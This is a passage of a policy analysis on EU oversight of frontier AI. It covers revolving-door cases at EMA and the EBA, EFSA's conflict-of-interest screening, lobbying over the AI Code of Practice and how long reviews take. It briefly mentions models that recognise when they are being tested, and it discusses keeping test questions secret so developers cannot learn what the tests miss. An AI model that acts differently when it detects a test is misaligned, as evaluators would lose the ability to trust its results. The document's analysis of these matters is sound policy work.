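Thomas Lönngren ran EMA for ten years, until the end of 2010. In late December he told the agency that he would start a consultancy and join company boards. EMA's board chair replied on 11 January that the agency had no objections, given his assurances that there was no conflict (European Medicines Agency, *Your letter re. future employment intentions*, 2011).

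Lönngren then took a contract with NDA, a consultancy that helps drug companies get their products approved. Consumer and health groups protested in an open letter, BEUC's *Conflict of interest for former EMA Executive Director Thomas Lönngren* (2011). In March, when he had held the contract for two months, EMA's board allowed the work to continue but set conditions for two years. The European Medicines Agency's *Decision of the Management Board under Article 16 of the Staff Regulations* (2011) barred him from taking a management or consulting role in a drug company, giving advice on particular products or having professional contact with EMA staff.

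Campaigners later discovered that he had set up his company two months before leaving EMA. ALTER-EU (2011), a coalition for lobbying transparency, published the finding with his reply that he had asked EMA for advice first and that the company became active only after he left. The Parliament considered the move a breach of EU conflict-of-interest rules. None of these critics showed that he had favoured a company while director.

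The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts common rules for bank supervision, had a similar case nine years later. In April 2019 a recruiter approached its executive director, Adam Farkas, about running the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, a lobby group for large banks. Farkas had interviews from May to July and told the EBA's chair about the job on 1 August, after receiving an offer. In the meantime he kept all his duties, including work on the EU's version of new international capital rules for banks.

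The EBA approved the move but barred Farkas from lobbying its staff for two years and, for 18 months, from helping the lobby group on subjects he had recently worked on. It argued that an outright ban would restrict his right to work. A coalition of civil society groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who upheld the complaint in May 2020. She found that the EBA should have forbidden the move and that, if this case did not justify a ban, no case would. Nobody could check whether Farkas shared what he knew with colleagues in private.

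She also criticised the EBA for letting him see confidential information for more than seven weeks after he announced his plans. But it was too late for the EBA to withdraw its permission, and he kept the new job.

The EBA then changed its rules and now normally cuts off access to confidential information once it learns that someone is leaving for the financial industry. Its job advertisements now mention the restrictions on later employment. It also barred Farkas from joining the board of a British finance lobby group, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 2168/2019/KR*. The Parliament Magazine's *European Ombudsman urges EU institutions to take tougher stance* reports that the Commission limited its own meetings with him until February 2022.

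The new rules still depend on staff disclosing that they are looking for another job. Farkas had been in contact with the recruiter for three and a half months before he told the EBA. An official supervising AI developers could complete two rounds of model tests in that time.

### How EFSA screens experts and what it costs

EFSA adopted stricter rules in June 2017. Economisti Associati's *Ex post evaluation of the Policy on Independence*, which EFSA commissioned and received in 2023, describes how they work:

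1. The expert declares interests from the past five years, including those of close family members.
2. The scientific unit compares the declaration with the panel's work. A job in industry or a financial investment in it rules the expert out entirely, while other interests depend on the subject and the expert's role.
3. EFSA's legal service confirms the assessment or asks for more information.
4. An expert who has ended a conflicting activity normally waits two years before joining, or five years before becoming a chair or vice-chair.
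5. EFSA publishes the declarations of its panel and working group members.

Experts with a smaller conflict can still take part in other work. By 2012 EFSA was excluding people from particular discussions, or letting them observe without a vote, and recording this in the minutes.

The evaluators concluded that the system was robust and had improved EFSA's reputation among EU institutions and scientists, but they found no sign that the public's trust in food safety had improved. They also doubted that EFSA would detect a deliberate lie, because its checks mostly compare a declaration with the same person's CV. EFSA found only six serious omissions through these checks between 2018 and 2022.

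The staff EFSA needed to screen experts for conflicts of interest rose from the equivalent of four full-time employees in 2019 to about ten in 2022, partly because of a software failure. EFSA expected to need 6.5 from 2024. Staffing at that level would be a heavy burden for the AI Office, whose safety unit has about 40 people, but the Office would also have far fewer experts to screen.

The loss of expertise is a more serious drawback. The evaluators found that EFSA had increasing difficulty recruiting suitable people, particularly in fields where companies fund most of the innovation. It relied more on "hearing experts", who can answer questions but play only a limited part in the work. It rarely granted waivers to people with conflicts, doing so for about 0.2% of the declarations it screened in 2022.

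EFSA's spending on outsourcing, especially to national institutes, rose from €8–9 million in 2019 to nearly €35 million in 2022, at least partly because its remit widened. The institutes' experts do not have to observe the cooling-off period, even when they draft a risk assessment. Strict rules within an agency do little good if the important work moves to people the rules do not cover.

Publication has limits too. *Requesting conflicts of interest declarations from the European Medicines Agency* (Boesen, Gøtzsche and Ioannidis, 2024) describes a three-year effort to obtain the declarations of the people who wrote EMA's guidelines on psychiatric drug trials. Campaigners also still object to EFSA's appointments. GMWatch, a site critical of genetically modified crops, reports that almost half of the 16 members of a recently appointed panel on such crops help to develop genetically engineered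 plants. People may disagree about whether that work is a conflict of interest or relevant experience.

### Why a tie does not prove bias

Companies tend to hire scientists who already think well of their products, so a scientist's favourable opinion may have come before the payment. *The Political Sociology of NICE*, a 2025 study of the British body that judges whether medicines are worth their cost, points out that one person's conflict of interest does not show that they acted improperly. It adds that theories of capture predict a regulator is more likely to serve industry when many of its people have such ties.

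Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied the votes of outside advisers to the FDA over about 15 years. Advisers with financial ties only to the company whose product was under review were more likely to vote for the product, but those with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. This does not prove that the money changed anyone's mind, but it suggests that an AI expert who has worked for one developer is a bigger risk than one who has worked for several.

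The evidence is mixed on whether people who leave for industry were lenient beforehand. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that credit rating analysts gave more generous ratings to companies that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the American securities regulator who later joined firms defending companies had mostly been tougher enforcers, perhaps because a tough record showed their skill. An AI evaluator could likewise impress a future employer by finding a flaw its own staff had missed.

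Officials with no ties to a company can still judge it poorly. In the Wirecard case, BaFin's officials took the company's side without job offers from it.

### The Scientific Panel and the Office's consultants

The AI Act's rules are stricter on paper than EFSA's were. Article 68 requires members of the Scientific Panel to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, not only those whose models they discuss. Members must publish a declaration of interests, and the AI Office must actively prevent conflicts.

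It makes sense to apply conflict-of-interest rules broadly in such a small industry. Ball argues that governments should regulate frontier companies instead of individual models, partly because Ball expects models to keep changing after release. Conflicts of interest should also be judged by company, because an expert who advises Google on one model has a relationship with the whole company. A finding against Google's main rival could also benefit Google.

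The Act does not define independence precisely, and academic AI research depends heavily on industry. A professor may receive free computing time from Google, have students who work at OpenAI in the summer and co-author papers with Anthropic's staff. If the Office excluded everyone with such links, it would lose many of the people best able to recognise a poor safety test. It could accept small grants and joint papers if members declared them, but exclude anyone who currently receives pay from a developer or depends on one for much of their research funding.

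Outside evaluators the Commission appoints to test a model under Article 92 must meet the same independence criteria as the panel. That rule may not cover consultants who only help design a test, although a biased design could do as much damage as a biased evaluator. The Office should put the panel's criteria into its contracts for technical help and require contractors to name their other AI clients.

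### Shares and job offers from the labs

Shareholdings are a greater problem in AI than in most regulated industries because many AI researchers receive much of their pay in shares. If an evaluator owned $1 million of shares in a former employer and a critical finding reduced their value by 6%, the evaluator would lose $60,000, which is more than the lowest annual salary in the AI Office's 2025 advertisements.

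Selling the shares is the simplest remedy, but employees of a private company often have to wait until it arranges a sale. Until then, the evaluator should not work on that company or its direct competitors, since restricting a competitor could raise the shares' value. Exempting broad investment funds would be sensible, because an ordinary pension fund probably owns shares in Microsoft and Google's parent company.

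The Office should also read new recruits' exit agreements, because an evaluator who had promised not to criticise a former employer could not report freely on it. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers included such a promise, and the company threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the condition and said it had never taken anyone's shares back.

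The EU's staff rules require officials and contract staff to report new jobs for two years after they leave, and allow their institution to forbid a job that conflicts with its interests. Farkas's case suggests the AI Office should act before staff leave. Staff should report serious job talks with a developer immediately and stop working on that developer's models the same day. To encourage honesty, the Office could promise that reporting an offer would not harm a person's career.

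The Commission's contracts make this harder because many of the Office's new specialists will have to leave within six years, and few employers outside the labs can use their skills. If the Office bars departing evaluators from joining a developer for a year, it should pay them for that year. Otherwise, good candidates may not apply. The main risk in that year is that a developer learns which dangers the Office's tests cannot detect, so the Office should also change its secret test questions whenever an evaluator leaves for a lab.

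National politicians need similar limits. Cédric O was France's digital minister until 2022. The next year he became an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder, and publicly opposed strict rules on general-purpose models. Rules that covered only the AI Office's staff would not have applied to him.

### Lobbying over the Code of Practice

Developers can also influence an oversight body by helping to write the standards it uses, even if they never hire or pay anyone who works there. Independent experts chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice in 2024 and 2025, and about a thousand people and organisations took part.

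In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl reported that model providers had received privileged access, including separate workshops with the chairs. Civil society groups had fewer chances to speak. The two groups also objected that the Commission had hired Wavestone, a consultancy that sold services based on Microsoft's AI products, to help with the process.

The AI Act gives companies a larger role than civil society and academics in drawing up codes. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite model providers to take part, while the other two groups may "support the process". Involving providers is practical because they know which requirements they can meet, but they also have the most to gain from weak requirements.

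The companies clearly influenced the Code, but did not get everything they wanted. The drafts became more lenient in some respects. In March 2025 the third draft made it optional to assess certain risks, such as large-scale discrimination, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested. The final Code still called for outside evaluation of the most capable models, with exceptions, although some companies had opposed this. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

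The Commission could make future revisions easier to judge by publishing each company's written comments and a record of that company's meetings with the chairs. The chairs could also explain who asked for each important change and why they agreed to it. Outsiders could then distinguish technical corrections from concessions, although developers would still be able to lobby.

### Whether to hire from the labs

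The strongest objection to strict rules is that only the labs can supply the necessary skills. A regulator without people who have trained a frontier model, or investigated why one behaved dangerously, might accept a weak safety case because it did not know what to ask. *Rethinking revolving door research*, a 2026 review, says that moves between industry and government can spread useful skills, but warns that people from industry can bring its outlook with them.

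The objection is convincing about past employment, since EASA and AISI both built their expertise partly by hiring from industry. It is a much weaker defence of current ties, because people can sell shares and end consulting contracts without losing any skill.

Corporate Europe Observatory suggests that industry experts should give evidence at hearings, but that only independent scientists should discuss it and write the opinion. This arrangement suits a food panel that reads studies, and the AI Office could use it to question a developer's staff. It would not be enough for testing a model, because the Office would also need people who can run the tests themselves.

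EFSA's two-year cooling-off period before a person can join would be too long for the Office's own staff, because much of what a researcher knew about frontier models would be out of date by then. A better rule would let former lab employees test other companies' models as soon as they have sold their shares, but keep them away from their former employer's models for a year or two.

Even this rule could leave a small office short of specialists. If the Office had three specialists in biological weapons and two had recently worked for the same developer, only one could test that developer's models. The Office could borrow a specialist from another government or let one of the two help under supervision. If it did the latter, it should publish the exception and have someone without ties to the developer write the conclusion.

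## How fast agencies finish reviews and change their rules

Even skilled, independent evaluators are of little use if they finish testing a model after its developer has replaced it. An oversight body has to decide individual cases quickly and update its rules as the technology changes. An agency can be good at one of these and bad at the other.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, EMA finished reviews within weeks of a company's application, but only by starting early and taking staff off other work. EASA can write new technical requirements in months because legislators let it do so without their involvement. Reviewing every frontier model on EMA's ordinary timetable would be pointless, but a shorter review of the biggest advances could work if it began while the developer was still training the model.

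### EMA's deadline and the real wait

EMA's committee has up to 210 days to assess a new medicine, as EMA's *Accelerated assessment* explains, but the clock stops while the company answers questions. According to EMA, the first pause usually lasts three months and the second one month, so an assessment takes about a year in all. Citeline's *EMA Tightens Clock-Stop Rules To Address Impact On Drug Approval Timelines* reports that in 2022 the pauses lasted longer on average than the assessment itself, and that EMA has since become stricter about extending them. A tighter deadline for officials would therefore leave much of the wait unchanged.

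For medicines of major public health interest, the committee can cut its time limit to 150 days, but it often misses this target with complicated products. *Accelerated assessment and conditional marketing authorisation* (Palmi, Pothet and Schussler-Lenz) describes nine advanced therapies, such as gene and cell treatments, that started on the faster timetable. Only one finished within 150 days, and four within 180.

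The EU has just shortened the ordinary limits. Under the new medicines law, EMA will have 180 days, again not counting pauses, and the Commission will have 46 days to decide instead of 67, according to Chambers' *EU reaches pharma package deal*. The combined limit falls from 277 days to 226. EMA expects to save time by reducing its scientific committees for human medicines from five to two. But EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) says most of the law will apply only from December 2028.

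### Rolling review of the COVID-19 vaccines

Normally a company finishes its trials and submits one complete dossier. In a rolling review, it sends EMA each batch of results as soon as it has them, and assessors examine the early batches while the trials continue. Each review cycle took about two weeks, according to EMA. The company applied formally once the evidence looked sufficient, and by then the assessors had read most of it.

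In the EU, the median time from formal application to authorisation was 22 days for the first four COVID-19 vaccines, according to *Comparison of COVID-19 Vaccine Approvals at the US Food and Drug Administration*. That figure leaves out the work EMA did before the application. Health Canada's median was 84 days, but companies had applied there about two months earlier, so Canadians did not wait meaningfully longer.

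EMA also gave scientific advice within 20 days instead of the usual 40 to 70, and took 20 days instead of 120 to review plans for testing medicines in children. It accepted trial results covering less than two months after vaccination if companies sent follow-up data later. Some of the speed therefore came from accepting less evidence at the start, which was reasonable when thousands of people were dying every week.

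The workload strained EMA's staff. EMA counted 58 rolling review packages and 13 initial applications between 2020 and 2023. Some companies filed too early and never produced the key data, which wasted assessors' time. According to the European Court of Auditors (2024), EMA stopped appointing a peer reviewer in 2021 to free up staff, and struggled to find national experts to lead assessments. People involved told the auditors that the workload was unsustainable. The auditors concluded that EMA could have used rolling review more selectively.

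Claessens, Beirne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people from industry and public bodies for *Future-Proofing European Pharmaceutical Regulatory and Market Access Practices Based on EU Learnings*. Many said regulators had halted other work to keep up. Both groups wanted rolling review in the next emergency but disagreed about using it routinely. One industry interviewee worried that regulators who followed a trial so closely might start to look like co-developers of the product.

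### Why chemical restrictions take years

A company waiting for a medicine's approval loses sales every day, so it wants a quick decision. A chemical restriction bans or limits a substance already on sale, so delay helps the company selling it. A public authority also has to justify the restriction, whereas the drug company itself has to show that its medicine should be approved.

A restriction is supposed to reach a vote by governments in a little over two years. The authority has a year to prepare its proposal, ECHA's two scientific committees have about another year to assess the risks and the economic effects, and the Commission then has three months to draft the law. The restriction on microplastics deliberately added to products took almost six years.

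| Stage of the microplastics restriction | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| ECHA prepares a proposal at the Commission's request | November 2017 – January 2019 | 14 |
| ECHA's committees assess it | January 2019 – December 2020 | 23 |
| The Commission drafts the restriction | December 2020 – August 2022 | 20 |
| Member states negotiate and vote, the Parliament and Council scrutinise it, and the Commission adopts it | August 2022 – September 2023 | 13 |

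Almost half of the 70 months passed after ECHA's scientists had finished their work. Manufacturers then got transition periods, which last up to 12 years for some make-up.

A broad proposal can also overwhelm the scientists who review it. In January 2023, five countries proposed restricting PFAS, a family of roughly 10,000 long-lasting chemicals used in products from frying pans to semiconductors. ECHA received more than 5,600 comments, and as of 2025 it planned to finish its committees' review in 2026.

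Withdrawing an AI model would resemble restricting a chemical more than approving a drug, because the Commission would have to build the case while the developer kept selling the model. A deadline for the AI Office's evaluators would not help much if commissioners could then take 20 months to decide, so the law should set a deadline for the commissioners too.

### How EASA updates its requirements

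The Parliament and the Council set the basic safety requirements for aviation, and the Commission adopts more detailed binding rules. Certification specifications, the technical standards for each kind of aircraft, rank below these rules, and EASA can amend them itself after a public consultation.

Special conditions fill gaps in the rules for a single new design, but EASA also used them for a new class of aircraft, electric air taxis. It published a draft in October 2018 and the final version nine months later, in July 2019, without needing a change in the law.

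How well a special condition works is limited by how well the regulator understands the new feature. In 2007 the FAA wrote special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787. In January 2013 batteries on two 787s overheated within ten days of each other, and authorities grounded the fleet.

EASA has used the same layers for AI in aircraft. It published a roadmap in February 2020. Its first guidance, published in December 2021, covered machine learning that assists pilots and other staff. In March 2024 it extended the guidance to systems that share tasks with people. It formally proposed detailed specifications only in November 2025, almost six years after the roadmap. Meanwhile, companies could plan their projects around the guidance, and EASA could turn parts of it into special conditions for a particular design.

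EASA could safely take six years because nobody may fly passengers with an AI system it has not approved. The AI Office is in a weaker position because developers can release models while it is still writing its guidance.

### What the Commission can change without a new law

*The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Act as potentially one of the EU's most adaptable digital laws. The Act states many duties broadly and leaves the details to instruments that are easier to change. Four ways of updating the rules matter most for frontier models.

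| Tool | Who has to agree | Binding? | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | The Commission | No | About three months from consultation to publication in 2025 |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts write it; the Commission and the AI Board assess it | No | Just over nine months to write |
| Delegated act | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Yes | Drafting, plus up to three months for objections, or six if extended |
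| Amendment to the Act | The Parliament and the Council | Yes | Under eight months for the Digital Omnibus |

A delegated act can change the amount of computing power above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but it cannot add an approval stage before release, because the Act does not delegate that power.

The Code of Practice comes closest to EASA's specifications. Thirteen independent experts, the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025. They published three drafts for comment and missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 by about ten weeks. By the start of August, 26 companies had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only part of the code, which shows the weakness of a voluntary code, although both companies still have to comply with the Act.

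The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years. That is slow for frontier AI, and companies that dislike a stricter version could decline to sign it. The AI Office could, as EASA does, publish temporary guidance on a single new danger, such as models that recognise when they are being tested, and add it to the Code later. The guidance would not be binding, but a developer that ignored it would have to explain how else it met its legal duties.

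The Act also requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, partly so that regulators can learn from supervised trials. The Digital Omnibus postponed the deadline by a year, to August 2027 (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026). *MARLA*, the 2026 paper, also cites a review of ten years of financial sandboxes that found little evidence of wider improvements in regulation. Regulators need a procedure for turning what they learn into new rules.

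The EU can amend the AI Act quickly, as it did with the Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and the Parliament and the Council adopted the following July. But the Omnibus mostly eased companies' duties, and lawmakers faced an August deadline, when the original rules would have taken effect. A law that imposed new duties on developers would probably meet more resistance. The original AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption.

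The medicines reform was slower still. The Commission proposed it in April 2023, and the Council did not settle its position until June 2025, according to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*. Pharmaceutical Online's *The EU Overhauls Pharma Laws* reports that officials are preparing more than 100 further measures to implement it. If an AI law followed the same timetable, a proposal made today would take effect in 2032. This is a good reason to put broad duties in the law and leave testing methods to instruments the regulator can change, as Schuett and colleagues propose.

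### A 210-day review of a frontier model

On 18 November 2026 Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). Four models in 49 days is about one every 12 days. If that pace continued, the number of newer models that appeared during a review would be:

newer models = length of review in days ÷ 12.25

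| Review | Days | Newer models at Google's autumn pace | Newer models at one release every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA's usual total, with pauses | 365 | 29.8 | 4.0 |
| EMA's current limit | 210 | 17.1 | 2.3 |
| EMA's new limit | 180 | 14.7 | 2.0 |
| Six weeks of testing | 42 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal stage for COVID-19 vaccines | 22 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The autumn pace was probably unusual, and some of the models were variants of one another. But even with a release every three months, two successors would appear before a 210-day review ended.

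If every model needed a review, then at the autumn pace a regulator with a 210-day procedure would be reviewing 17 Google models at any time. Even six-week tests would overlap, and at the earlier upper estimate of 48 testers per model, the regulator would need about 165 testers for Google's models alone. It therefore has to review fewer models as well as shorten its reviews.

### Reviewing fewer models and starting earlier

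An agency could examine how a developer works and then let it release routine updates without a separate review. EASA does something similar when it approves a manufacturer's design organisation. The FDA tried a version for medical software with nine companies between 2017 and 2022, but concluded that it would need new legal powers to adopt it. For frontier AI, a process review could check whether the developer runs the right tests, acts on bad results and gives its safety staff the power to stop a release. It could not show what a new model can do, because dangerous capabilities sometimes surprise even developers with good procedures.

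The regulator would therefore still have to test models that are much more capable than their predecessors. In aviation, an approved manufacturer can clear minor design changes itself, but major ones go to EASA. The Code of Practice similarly allows less testing of a model that is at least as safe as one the developer has already fully assessed.

Developers would have a reason to call every change minor. Boeing's expansion of MCAS shows how much a regulator can miss when it does not learn of a change. Small changes can also add up to a large one without triggering a review. Suppose a 20% improvement on an agreed test triggers a review, and each new model improves on the last by 10%. No single release would trigger one, but the second would be 21% better than the last model the regulator examined (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21). The law should therefore require each model to be compared with the last one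 that went through a full review. The regulator should also review a few randomly chosen updates that developers have called minor.

Rolling submission would suit these larger reviews. The AI Act already requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will reach the computing threshold, which can be before training ends. The developer could then submit test results at agreed points during training, and the AI Office could run its own tests on unfinished versions. Late training can change a model's behaviour considerably, so the Office would have to repeat the most important tests on the final version. But its testing tools would already be working and it would know which problems to look for, so two or three weeks might be enough for this last round.

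EMA's experience suggests limiting rolling review to a few models that are close to release. During the pandemic, the agency accepted products for rolling review only if it expected a formal application within four months. The Office should also assign the final assessment to someone outside the team that followed the training, so that evaluators do not judge a model they helped to improve.

None of this would help with a danger that appears after release. Medicines regulators mostly want emergency powers to approve products sooner. EMA has argued for a temporary emergency authorisation that would make medicines available even earlier in a crisis. An AI regulator would more often need to stop a product quickly, as EASA did when it suspended the 737 MAX two days after the second crash.

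The Commission can already impose interim measures, but only after a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the law. Legislators could add a power to suspend a model for perhaps 14 days if specified evidence showed a severe danger, even if no one yet knew whether the developer was at fault. The suspension would lapse unless the Commission justified a longer one. Officials would sometimes be wrong, and the short limit would reduce the cost of their mistakes to businesses that relied on the model.

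### Whether delay is a cost or a benefit

The delay a review causes may be useful, because it would give evaluators time to look for rare dangers and software companies time to fix flaws that a new model could exploit. Mistakes can also be irreversible in a way that a few weeks' delay usually is not. Amodei uses similar reasoning to propose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

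Delaying a release also does harm, as delaying the vaccines would have done. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders as well as attackers, and scientists and doctors lose time while they wait for a new model. Delay could also leave people using a more dangerous model, because the new one may be safer than the one already on sale. For example, two newer Anthropic models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the same scenario, although they may have recognised the test.

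Officials may underestimate these costs because the public blames them for approving dangerous products but seldom for delaying useful ones. If a delay applied only to public release, the developer's own staff could keep using the model, which might widen the gap between what developers have and what everyone else can defend against.

The argument for delay is therefore strongest for large increases in capability, and the delay should restrict risky internal use as well as sales. Fixes that only strengthen a model's safeguards should go out immediately and be reviewed afterwards. A deadline for the larger reviews would protect developers from waiting indefinitely, but the FDA's experience with drugs approved just before a deadline suggests it should not be too rigid. The Office could have one short extension if it published what it still needed to find out and whether the developer had made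 the review late.
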